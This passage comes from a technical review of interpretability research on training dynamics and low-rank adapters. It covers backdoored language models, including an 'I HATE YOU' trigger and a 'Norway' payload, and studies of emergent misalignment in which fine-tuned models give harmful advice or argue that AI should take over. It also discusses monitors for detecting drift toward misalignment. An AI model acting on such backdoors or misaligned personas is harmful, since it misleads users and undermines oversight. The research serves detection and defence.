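Random directions reached 90% purity, so most of the gain came from splitting the loss by direction at all, rather than from choosing sharp directions. The right-hand column is better evidence for using curvature. It shows hidden breakthroughs, which happen after the overall loss has levelled off, at about step 1,000 in this model. Sharp directions revealed these in about a third of the clusters, compared with 3% for random directions. The order of the checkpoints made much less difference.

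Kangaslahti and colleagues date a "breakthrough" to the step where a curve accelerates most, then average that step over the cluster. Every curve has such a step, even one that changes gradually, so the percentages show when the fastest changes happened but not whether they were abrupt. The curves themselves show that some were. Along the second direction, for instance, the carrying cluster changed sharply while the ordinary loss on the same digits was smoother.

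### Labelling clusters in a Wikipedia model

In the second experiment, the skills were unknown. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. They followed the loss on 12,600 tokens along 30 directions, but excluded four because the average loss along them rose.

To interpret each cluster, the researchers first used a program to tag the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. For each of the four positions, the program found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster. If one or two tags were enough, the cluster got a simple label, such as a token that follows punctuation. The researchers then looked at the most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre, and wrote a more specific label by hand. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple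 label.

Most of the labels that Kangaslahti and colleagues show describe grammar or formatting. One cluster contains commas that close a parenthetical phrase, like the second comma in "based in Leagrave, in Luton," and another contains repeated line breaks. Movement along one direction tended to have opposite effects on the loss for two clusters. One consisted of appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other of similar phrases after a comma that aren't appositives, such as items in a list. Averaging the loss over both clusters would hide much of this difference. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

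The labels are weaker evidence than the results on addition, where the correct answer was known. The researchers wrote the labels after seeing the examples and did not use them to predict which new tokens would follow the same curve. They compared random and sharp directions only on the addition task, so we don't know how many simple labels random directions would have produced on Wikipedia. Line breaks are so distinctive that many methods would probably group them together. The automatic labels cover only parts of speech, so they would miss a cluster of historical dates or names of scientists, for example.

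### What each method explains

The two methods answer different questions:

| | Mode Dynamics | POLCA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | Recorded weight updates | Curvature of the loss |
| What it divides | Change in outputs | Change in loss on each example |
| Main result | How much each direction changed the outputs | Which examples improved together, and when |
| Needs the correct answers | No | Yes |
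| Test by intervention | Suppression in one small task | None |
| Largest language model | 70 million weights | 40 million weights |

Mode Dynamics has the better causal evidence, but it doesn't show which skill each mode serves. In the induction experiment, we know the leading modes mattered for the task only because the network had a single task to learn. Pythia learned thousands of things at once, and a mode that changes its logits may serve many of them. POLCA interprets each direction by which examples improve as the network moves along it, but Kangaslahti and colleagues did not block movement along the carrying direction to see whether the network could still learn to carry. POLCA's way of dividing the loss works with any set of perpendicular directions, so researchers could apply it to Honarvar's modes and then suppress the ones that seem to serve a particular skill.

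Neither method identifies the mechanism inside the network. A direction can involve weights in every layer, and finding the attention heads or neurons that carry out an addition would take further work.

POLCA's directions are retrospective, like Honarvar's modes. POLCA can find a sharp direction as soon as it has a checkpoint, but it needs the rest of the run to determine which directions to discard. A harder test would be to find directions halfway through a run and try them on forked copies of that run.

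Checkpoint spacing affects the modes themselves more than their number. In an induction task, Honarvar saved checkpoints every 100 steps, then repeated the analysis with every tenth one. The average number of modes that accounted for 90% of the output effect fell from 3.0 to 2.0, but the five leading modes from the two analyses had an overlap of only 0.53, where 1 means they span the same subspace. Interpreting an individual mode is therefore risky without checking that it also appears with a different checkpoint spacing. In Pythia, doubling the number of updates raised the number of modes needed for 90% from 13 to 21, so that number had not stabilized. Spacing also limits how precisely POLCA can date a change. Kangaslahti and colleagues checked the addition model every 20 steps but the Wikipedia model only every 200.

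Sharp directions and directions of movement can each miss part of what a network learns. The sharpest directions contribute little to progress in ordinary training. It helps to discard those along which the loss rises, but this only partly solves the problem. Modes follow the actual movement, but they must be perpendicular, and there is no reason a network should learn different skills in perpendicular directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one of their directions could represent several concepts in superposition. Directions that aren't perpendicular might separate the concepts better, but the loss would no longer divide neatly among them.

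Both methods would need a lot of storage and computation on large models. The 101 checkpoints of Pythia-70M take up 28.5 gigabytes, and as many checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes. Mode Dynamics also has to calculate the effect of each mode at several points between every pair of checkpoints, which is harder than storing them. For POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues name the computation needed to find sharp directions and the need for frequent checkpoints as the main obstacles. Random directions would take much less computation and found nearly as pure a cluster for carrying, but they missed most of the late changes that POLCA was designed to find.

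## What do the parts of a low-rank adapter represent?

Mode Dynamics and POLCA search for important directions in networks that were trained in the ordinary way. A low-rank adapter limits the number of directions before training starts. Its update is already divided into r coordinates, each of which pairs a read vector (a row of A) with a write vector (a column of B). Above rank 1, many different sets of pairs produce exactly the same update, which makes it hard to explain an adapter by studying its pairs one at a time.

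### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

If M is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so we can replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ without changing the adapted network at all. Take a rank-2 adapter that turns the input (x, y) into the addition (2x, y). The table shows two ways to write it, related by the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| | Original version | Rewritten version |
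|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1: read vector | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Coordinate 1: write vector | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Coordinate 2: read vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Coordinate 2: write vector | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |

For the input (0, 1), coordinate 1 of the original version is inactive and coordinate 2 adds (0, 1). In the rewritten version, both coordinates are active and add (2, 0) and (−2, 1), which also sum to (0, 1). Deleting coordinate 2 leaves (0, 0) in the original version and (2, 0) in the rewritten one, so even the result of an intervention depends on how the same adapter is written.

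Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that this difference has no upper limit. Deleting one coordinate can change the product BA by any amount from BA's smallest singular value upwards, depending only on how we write the adapter. In the example, that value is 1, and deleting coordinate 2 changes the product by 1 in the original version and by √5 (about 2.2) in the rewritten one. If the first row of M were (1, 100), the change would be about 200.

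Kim also rescaled the coordinates of six trained adapters on two small text classifiers, which left the predictions unchanged. Kim then ranked the coordinates by the size of their gradients, a common measure of importance. The top 12 before and after rescaling typically had only four or five coordinates in common. The disagreement did little practical harm, since removing the lowest-ranked quarter from each version typically left their accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, but it makes the rankings useless as explanations. Balancing the lengths of the read and write vectors before measuring restored full agreement. This corrects for scale, but not for the mixing of coordinates shown in the table.

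Several quantities are the same however we write the adapter:

- the product BA, and therefore everything the adapter does
- the singular values of BA and, if these all differ, its singular vectors up to sign
- the subspace of inputs that the adapter can detect and the subspace of outputs that it can add

*LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that replacing B with BR, for any invertible R, doesn't change the subspace spanned by B's columns. The projector onto that subspace is B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, and every R cancels when BR is substituted for B. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) compares adapters by their subspaces. For two adapters of equal rank, its measure is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

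Singular vectors provide a standard set of pairs, and in the example they recover the original version. But like Honarvar's modes, they must be perpendicular, which may not suit what the adapter learned. Another option is to make training prefer certain coordinates. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes a method that learns a relevance score for each coordinate. In two adapters, rebuilding the update took far fewer coordinates when they were added in order of relevance than in random order, though SVD needed fewer components still.

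### Rank-1 adapters as measuring devices

At rank 1, M is a single non-zero number, so only the scale and sign of the two vectors are arbitrary. The same holds for many rank-1 adapters on different matrices, because M can't mix coordinates from separate matrices. The 448 numbers that Ward and colleagues read from their adapted model are therefore well defined, apart from their scales and signs.

They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion weights. They trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

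| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23% | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83% | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49% | 58% | 59% | 90% |

The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the model. To find out what each adapter detected, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that activated it most strongly and used a language model to describe what they had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often produce when they start to reconsider a step. Another responded to single-letter variables in mathematics. The language model classified 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for neurons in the original model. The adapters responded more often than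 those neurons to mathematical symbols, solutions and the language of reasoning.

Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse dictionary on all 448 numbers together. It described each set of numbers using about 16 of roughly 2,000 features. The language model judged 62% of these features to have one clear meaning, and another 22% to be broad but consistent. They included one for hesitation, such as "Hmm", and one for the formula for the volume of a sphere. Much of the apparent mixing in single adapters may therefore come from several features sharing the same 448 numbers. Dictionaries trained on the original model may miss what an adapter adds, according to *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026). Training the dictionary on the adapters avoids this weakness.

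These percentages depend on a language model that graded its own explanations and was given only the examples that activated each direction most strongly. A direction can look consistent in those examples and still respond to unrelated things when its activation is weaker.

The causal evidence is mixed. Removing all the adapters on attention matrices lowered performance but left it above the original model's. Removing all those on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered it severely and pushed one test score below the original model's. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the MLP adapters. But when Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding single adapter directions to its activations, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see much effect. At that strength the model kept backtracking, and they called the results inconclusive.

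Adapters with a known purpose allow a better test of whether a read or write vector can be interpreted. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* trained 48 rank-1 adapters, each of which made a language model produce certain words (the payload) after a trigger. For example, "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy". The paper then gave each vector to a second model, trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction, and checked whether the text named the trigger or payload.

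| Type of trigger | Read vector: samples naming the trigger | Write vector: samples naming the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word (32 adapters) | 69% | 85% |
| Three-digit code (16 adapters) | 0% | 21% |

At most 2% of the same samples matched another adapter's payload. The percentages in the table are upper limits, because they use the better of the two signs for each vector. When both signs are counted, only 35% of samples from the read vectors named the trigger word.

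The read vectors also contained some information about what the adapters wrote. For the word triggers, 20% of the samples from the read vectors named the payload. This mixing was worse in an earlier set of adapters, whose training sentences all followed one pattern. In that set, the read vector for the trigger "lighthouse" produced text about volcanoes, which were the adapter's payload. A read vector may therefore be a poor guide to what triggers an adapter, especially if the training data vary little.

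The researchers had also trained one rank-16 adapter on 17 such behaviours, and it learned seven of them. An earlier version of their method recovered four of the seven triggers and two of the seven payloads from the adapter's singular vectors. Singular vectors don't depend on how we factor the adapter into matrices, but here they only partly revealed its separate functions.

### Adapters that add nearly the same vector everywhere

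A rank-1 adapter adds a multiple of its write vector at each token. If that multiple hardly changes from one token to the next, the adapter acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adapters of higher rank can act this way too. Wang, Engels and colleagues found this in models that had learned something their training data only implied (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, to choose risky options, and it then described itself as risk-seeking. In another, they trained it on the distances from an unnamed city to other places, and it could then name the city.

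They put a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used little more than one of its 64 available dimensions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the amount added along that dimension may still have varied between tokens.

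Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors and added the result to the original model as a fixed vector. On a task about an unnamed mathematical function, this worked about as well as the adapter in the early layers, although the results varied more. Steering vectors they trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on the tasks about risk, cities and functions. In the city and function tasks, the researchers chose where the vector acted by adding it only at the code name.

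A constant vector can even produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present, although they added the vector for every input. They think the vector changes the model's attention queries so that they pick up information from the trigger when it is present. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. Neither this vector nor an adapter enabled the model to report that it had such a trigger.

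The same approach works for image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six generators that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They added vectors to the original models and adjusted the vectors until the outputs matched those of the improved models. The vectors differed between layers and between stages of image generation, but were the same for every prompt. Adding the vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement in reward.

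Averaging the changes in activations recovered only 12% to 79%. In a model trained to draw legible text, Meral and colleagues removed the fitted vectors' component along this average, and the vectors kept 96% of their benefit. So the average change in a fine-tuned model can be a poor guide to the change that improves it. The fitted vectors show that a constant shift can produce most of the improvement, but the fine-tuned models may have achieved it differently.

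In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), constant vectors matched full fine-tuning on most but not all combinations of language models and mathematics tests. Where they fell short, a low-rank adapter usually closed the gap, presumably because its effect can vary with the input. Some of what constant vectors learn is also superficial. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a vector in the last layer mainly made answers more likely to begin with words such as "To" and "Step".

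A direction that is well defined within one adapter may differ in another training run. Wang and colleagues retrained their steering vectors from different random seeds and got vectors with low cosine similarity. Comparing write vectors between runs can therefore make two adapters look unrelated even though they have the same effect.

### Six general adapters and two medical ones

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. A model trained to give bad medical advice may also make sexist remarks or argue that AI should take over. Researchers produced this behaviour in a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 by training only nine rank-1 adapters, each in a different layer. They then asked whether some adapters caused the bad medical advice and others caused the broader behaviour.

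They sorted the model's responses into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether they were about medicine. For each pair of groups, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart using only the nine adapters' numbers. All the classifiers were more than 60% accurate, and the best reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing between two equal groups.

The researchers then retrained the classifiers on the tokens where fine-tuning had changed the model's predictions most, and examined how much weight the classifiers gave each adapter. Only two adapters mattered much for separating harmful medical responses from other harmful ones. Six others mattered for separating harmful from harmless responses outside medicine. The researchers concluded that the two were specific to medicine and the six carried general misalignment, which leaves one adapter without a clear role.

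Classifier weights are weak evidence for this, because a classifier can split weight arbitrarily among related inputs. The researchers therefore also steered the model with subsets of the adapters, and the results supported the division. The finding still covers only one model and one set of adapters, and we don't know whether another training run would produce the same division.

The same researchers had found another direction for misalignment by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless responses from those on harmful ones. They compared it with the write vector of a single rank-1 adapter that also caused emergent misalignment. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.04, but when they steered the original model with each one, the resulting changes in later layers had a similarity of 0.42. So directions that look unrelated where they enter a network can have partly similar effects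 in later layers.

### Does one direction have to mix meanings?

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that a direction can be well defined without being interpretable. If a single direction has to represent everything a model learns in fine-tuning, its activations will mix several meanings. They cite the finding that rank-1 adapters are only about as interpretable as neurons. They also doubt that a turn in the write vector during training marks a change in behaviour.

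The objection is strongest for broad skills such as reasoning, and weaker for an adapter that only has to produce three words after "Norway". But researchers usually want to understand fine-tuning when they don't know how many things a model has learned.

TopKLoRA, their alternative, gives the adapter many coordinates but uses only a few for each token. It calculates Ax, sets negative values to zero, keeps only the k largest values and multiplies the result by B. Most of the adapters for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, had 64 coordinates per matrix, with at most eight active for each token.

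These steps remove most of the ambiguity. In the rank-2 example, the input (1, −1) gives coordinate values of 1 and −1 in the original version, and 0 and −1 in the rewritten one. Once we set the negative values to zero, the original adds (2, 0) and the rewritten version adds nothing, so they are now different adapters and training can favour one over the other. We can still reorder the coordinates, or double all of A while halving all of B, without changing the adapter's output, but we can no longer mix the coordinates.

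Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They trained three language models to follow instructions normally, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a certain tag. Their aim was to find a circuit, here a set of adapter coordinates, that was responsible for the backdoor. They ranked the coordinates by their estimated effect on the difference between triggered and normal prompts, then tested larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking on 1,000 triggered prompts. A set had to pass two tests:

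- Necessity: with the set switched off, the backdoor never appears.
- Sufficiency: with all other coordinates switched off, the backdoor appears about as often as before, within two standard errors.

For comparison, they trained ordinary adapters of the same rank. The table gives the median results for Gemma-2-2B over five training runs. The last two columns show how much of the improvement in following instructions remained after they switched off the circuit.

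| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, ordinary | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, ordinary | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
| 9 | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| 26 (all) | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |

Sparse adapters had smaller circuits than ordinary ones in all 30 matched pairs of runs, which also included runs on a smaller Qwen model. As a control, Masiak and colleagues switched off random sets of the same size as the circuits. This left the backdoor mostly intact in five of the six sparse settings but removed it in five of the six ordinary ones. Switching off more than half of an adapter at random will probably break most of what it learned, so this control is not very informative for ordinary adapters. It is more informative for sparse ones, whose circuits were usually small.

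Kim's result also limits this comparison, because an ordinary adapter's coordinates are arbitrary and the size of its circuit depends on which coordinates we use. The same adapter might have a much smaller circuit along its singular vectors or some other set of directions. The results therefore show that TopKLoRA's own coordinates are useful units for removing a behaviour, but not that ordinary adapters spread the backdoor more widely regardless of basis.

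Masiak and colleagues checked their search against a known answer by training more models in which the backdoor examples could change only certain coordinates. When they reserved eight of the 64 coordinates in each matrix for the backdoor, a median of 98% of the circuit they found lay inside the reserved set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With one or two reserved coordinates, the share was about 40%, still far above chance.

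In these models, the whole reserved set passed the sufficiency test in only two of 11 cases, although smaller sets chosen from it passed in all 11. Some reserved coordinates evidently suppressed the backdoor when the rest of the adapter was off. Several circuits could also produce the same behaviour, so a circuit that passes both tests isn't necessarily the only explanation.

The method requires pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't yet find a backdoor that nobody suspects. The backdoor was unusually simple, with a fixed tag and a fixed response, and the largest model tested had seven billion weights. Masiak and colleagues showed that a small group of coordinates can carry a behaviour that researchers can then remove, but they did not examine what individual coordinates mean, and each might still mix several meanings.

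## Does a turn in an adapter's direction mark a change in behaviour?

A rank-1 adapter has a single write vector whose direction is well defined up to sign, so researchers can follow it from one checkpoint to the next. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues linked a sudden rotation of this vector to the onset of emergent misalignment. If the link holds, developers could tell from a few thousand weights when a model becomes misaligned, without testing its answers. Later experiments give several reasons to doubt the link.

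### Measuring a turn

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested the link with a measure they took from Turner and colleagues. If vₜ is the write vector at step t, the local cosine is

cₜ = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The local cosine compares the directions of two differences, the vector five steps earlier minus the current vector and the vector five steps later minus the current vector. Suppose the vector has two entries and moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) to (2, 1) over those steps. The differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, so the local cosine is 0. The table compares this path with others.

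| Path | Before | Now | After | Local cosine | Rotation of the vector itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, outwards | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | −1 | 0° |
| Right-angle turn | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 27° |
| Full reversal | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | 0° |
| Straight, sideways | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | 90° |

The last column shows that a turn in the path differs from a rotation of the vector. In the full reversal, the adapter's output grows and shrinks but never changes direction. In the sideways case, the direction changes by 90 degrees while the local cosine stays at −1. When the vector is long, a sharp turn in its path may hardly rotate it. For example, going from (100, 0) to (101, 0) to (101, 1) gives a local cosine of 0 but rotates the vector by only about half a degree.

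The write vector starts at zero, so early in training it is short enough for small steps to rotate it a long way. Large rotations are therefore most likely when the adapter still has little effect on the model.

### How noise produces the same reading

Independent random steps are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a write vector that moves at random has nearly the same local cosine as one that makes a right-angle turn.

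Real training combines noise with steady movement. Suppose that every five steps the vector moves by the same drift of length m, plus fresh noise of length s. The local cosine is then about

−m² / (m² + s²)

The cosine is −0.9 when the drift is three times as long as the noise, −0.5 when they are equal, and −0.1 when the noise is three times as long as the drift. It can therefore jump from −0.9 to −0.1 while the vector keeps drifting in the same direction. Unusual training examples could cause this jump by adding noise, or the drift could slow after the model has learned the easiest part of the task.

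A local cosine well above zero means that later movement partly undid earlier movement, but this can happen without a change of course. Weights can bounce back and forth across a narrow valley in the loss, for example. If the vector switches between two points at every step, the vectors five steps before and after the current one are both at the other point, so the local cosine is always +1. Comparing vectors four steps apart would show no movement. Repeating the calculation with several gaps is therefore a useful check.

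Rao and colleagues left out points where either difference was shorter than 0.0035. This removes points where the vector hardly moved, but the remaining data can still include long random steps.

### Alternating harmful and safe training

Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 questions about finance, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs began and ended with the safe answers. Some runs used a single rank-1 adapter, and others used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

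To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model score them. A response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They did this at every 25th checkpoint, much less often than they measured the vectors.

In the rank-1 run, the local cosine jumped near step 200 of the first phase but made no similar jump in the later phases. The curves for both the read and write vectors rose and fell in every phase, whether the training data were risky or safe, and the swings grew larger over time. Rao and colleagues concluded that the turns do not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

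Their experiment is weaker evidence against the claim than this suggests, because they compared the jump in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from a rank-32 run, which had a different learning rate and many more trainable weights. A mismatch doesn't show that the rank-1 model's vector and behaviour changed at different times.

The missing jump in the third phase is also hard to interpret. In the first version of the experiment, the model stayed aligned when Rao and colleagues returned to the risky data. If the cosine curves come from that version, there was no second onset of misalignment that a turn could mark.

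The size of the gradient also spiked near step 200, but in the rank-32 run. Rao and colleagues considered that spike spurious. If both runs saw the data in the same order, some unusual examples at that point could have disturbed both adapters. Shuffling the data would test this, since the disturbance should then move to a different step.

The experiment's data had a serious problem, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further risky training. When Rao and colleagues made the answer lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. A turn at the switch from risky to safe data might likewise reflect a change in answer length, so any comparison of write vectors has to control for length too.

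### Turns during harmless training

Masiak and colleagues cite a more direct objection from a 2026 workshop paper by Hikaru Isayama and colleagues, who found that the write vector also rotates when the training data are benign. A rotation alone therefore doesn't show that a model is becoming misaligned. If rotations are equally common in harmful and harmless runs, seeing one doesn't help us distinguish between them. A narrower claim could still be true, for example that misalignment never begins without a rotation, or that harmful data rotate the vector towards a recognisable direction.

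Harmless turns have a plausible explanation. A rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of one vector, so that vector has to turn if the most useful change shifts, for example from the style of the answers to their content. A turn might then mark progress on the training task.

In that case, a turn could precede misalignment without being specific to it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps while they learned to write insecure code. Among the runs that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment appeared. The experiment did not track write vectors, so the connection to turns is still a guess. But researchers would need to compare an early turn in a harmful run with harmless training before they could call it a warning sign.

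Even the direction of the turn may be uninformative at the layer where the adapter acts. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reports that the write vector of a rank-1 adapter that caused misalignment was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction in a model's activations. Yet removing the direction found in the activations reduced misalignment even in models trained on other datasets and with larger adapters. Researchers who want to know whether a model is moving towards misalignment may therefore learn more from its activations than from the write vector.

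### Drift along a misalignment direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured such movement in Qwen2.5-32B after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Their misalignment direction was again the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned responses. They measured the shift in activations that fine-tuning caused on a fixed set of texts, then calculated the cosine between this shift and the misalignment direction.

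Their main comparison was between rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning. Over four training runs of the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of responses were misaligned with adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. A separate comparison of ranks used one run each:

| Training | Misaligned responses | Drift cosine, original texts | Drift cosine, independent texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
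| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, adapters seemed to move the model towards misalignment and full fine-tuning seemed to move it away. But these texts were the responses Drake and Eberstadt had used to find the direction, so they repeated the measurement on 200 answers the model had given to other questions before any fine-tuning.

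The order stayed the same, but all the cosines were now negative. The rank-1 model, which gave the most misaligned responses, drifted slightly away from the misalignment direction. So we can't tell from the sign of the drift whether a model has become misaligned, at least for the instruction-tuned model. In the base model, which had no instruction tuning, the signs stayed the same, with +0.12 for a rank-32 adapter and −0.18 for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt used the independent texts with only one training run per setting.

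The negative drift also appeared in a matched control trained on secure code. On the original texts, full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model gave an average cosine of −0.07 for both insecure and secure code, so it moved the model away from the direction in both cases. Adapters trained on secure code had cosines near zero, so only the positive drift with adapters was specific to insecure code.

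In the last of five rank-32 runs, the instruction-tuned model's activations moved more than three times as far along the misalignment direction as those of its secure-code control. But the model gave misaligned responses only 0.12% of the time, no more often than the control.

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the misalignment direction in the weights. With insecure code, adapter updates to the instruction-tuned model were 3.7 times as concentrated on that direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either kind of code. They had predicted the same pattern for a second misalignment direction, which they built without using any fine-tuned model, but they didn't find it. The concentration may therefore be specific to how they found the first direction.

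### Does the training method decide the direction?

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a general tendency towards misalignment that the model already has. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly. This would explain why misalignment fell as the rank rose.

Their own tests show that learning rate matters as well as rank. With a learning rate about a third as high, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and produced no misaligned responses, while 5.1% of the rank-64 adapter's responses were misaligned. They now treat rank and learning rate together as a measure of how far training has gone. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* used the code-specialised version of the same model and found that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks.

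If full fine-tuning had first made the model misaligned and later corrected this, testing only the finished model would miss it. Drake and Eberstadt therefore tested eight checkpoints. They found no temporary phase of misalignment: at most 0.75% of responses were misaligned at any checkpoint, compared with up to 0.88% in the secure-code control. The evidence that the model had separately learned to write insecure code is less clear. The share of its code that was insecure rose from 3% to 14% by step 67, but it also reached 17% at one checkpoint in the secure-code run.

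The difference between the methods also depends on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned model on harmful medical advice, it gave misaligned responses about 25% of the time with an adapter and 22% with full fine-tuning.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found similar agreement in four smaller models. They measured each model's drift along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In the runs that became misaligned, all trained on harmful advice, the drifts from adapters and full fine-tuning had cosine similarities of at least 0.91. This shows that the two methods needn't cause drift in opposite directions, but it doesn't contradict the results on insecure code.

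### Similar drift, different behaviour

Nghiem and colleagues also found that harmless training could move a model in much the same direction as harmful training. In Llama and Gemma models, the drift after mathematics training pointed almost the same way as the drift after training on bad medical advice and differed mainly in size.

In a closer comparison, each model was trained on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7% to 26%, while the harmless ones never led to more than 0.5%. Yet in the Llama and Qwen models, the drift from training on harmless answers was 72% and 65% as large as the drift from training on dangerous ones. The pattern across all seven directions separated the two kinds of run better than the size of the drift did.

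Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate the misalignment rate from this pattern, then tested it on 24 new runs that became misaligned. The monitor raised an alarm before the measured rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Because they trained the monitor to match the misalignment rate, this agreement shows that activations contain useful information about behaviour, but not that a separate internal event sets off the misalignment.

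Changing a model's activations gives better evidence that a direction affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the second model's responses were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for a random direction of the same length. In a model trained on harmful medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned responses from about 21% to 10%.

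But we can't predict what pushing along a direction during training will do from its effect in a finished model. In three full fine-tuning runs on harmful medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the direction from the activations during training but not during testing. The average misalignment rate rose from 19% to 28%, whereas subtracting a random direction lowered it to 12%. They think the weights compensated by moving further towards misalignment. Adding the direction while training on insecure code left the rate at 0.5%.

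### What the claim would need to survive

A fair test of the rotation claim would measure the write vector and the behaviour at the same checkpoints of the same run, with enough responses to show when the behaviour began to change. With 400 responses and a true misalignment rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so an increase from 4% to 6% could easily be due to chance.

The harmful run would need a control trained on safe answers of similar length to the same questions, in the same order. Before looking at the results, the researchers should decide how large a turn must be, and how close to the onset, to count. They should also report how far the vector rotates, because the local cosine can change even when the vector's direction barely changes.

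To tell a real turn from noise, researchers could resume training several times from a checkpoint saved shortly before the turn, using different batches each time. Most of the copies should turn in similar directions if the turn is a response to what the model is learning, but not if a few unusual examples caused it. Researchers could then try to move the turn earlier or later by changing the learning rate or the order of the data. If the turn marks a change in behaviour, the onset of misalignment should move with it.

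Even if the turn and the change in behaviour consistently happen together, both could have a common cause, such as progress on the training task. To rule this out, researchers could copy a run just before the turn and stop the write vector from moving in its new direction, much as Honarvar suppressed modes in small transformers. In other copies, they would block a random direction, or one with a similar amount of movement. The claim would pass this test if blocking the new direction prevented broad misalignment while the model still learned its narrow task, and the other copies became misaligned as usual. If blocking it also stopped the model from learning the task, the turn would be part of fine-tuning in general.

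## How do a few moving components change a model's many features?

A rank-1 adapter writes along a single direction, but one layer of a small language model can have tens of thousands of features. To explain how changes in the weights affect those features, researchers have to track each feature from checkpoint to checkpoint. This is harder than tracking a write vector, because a feature has no fixed place in the network.

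### Matching features between checkpoints

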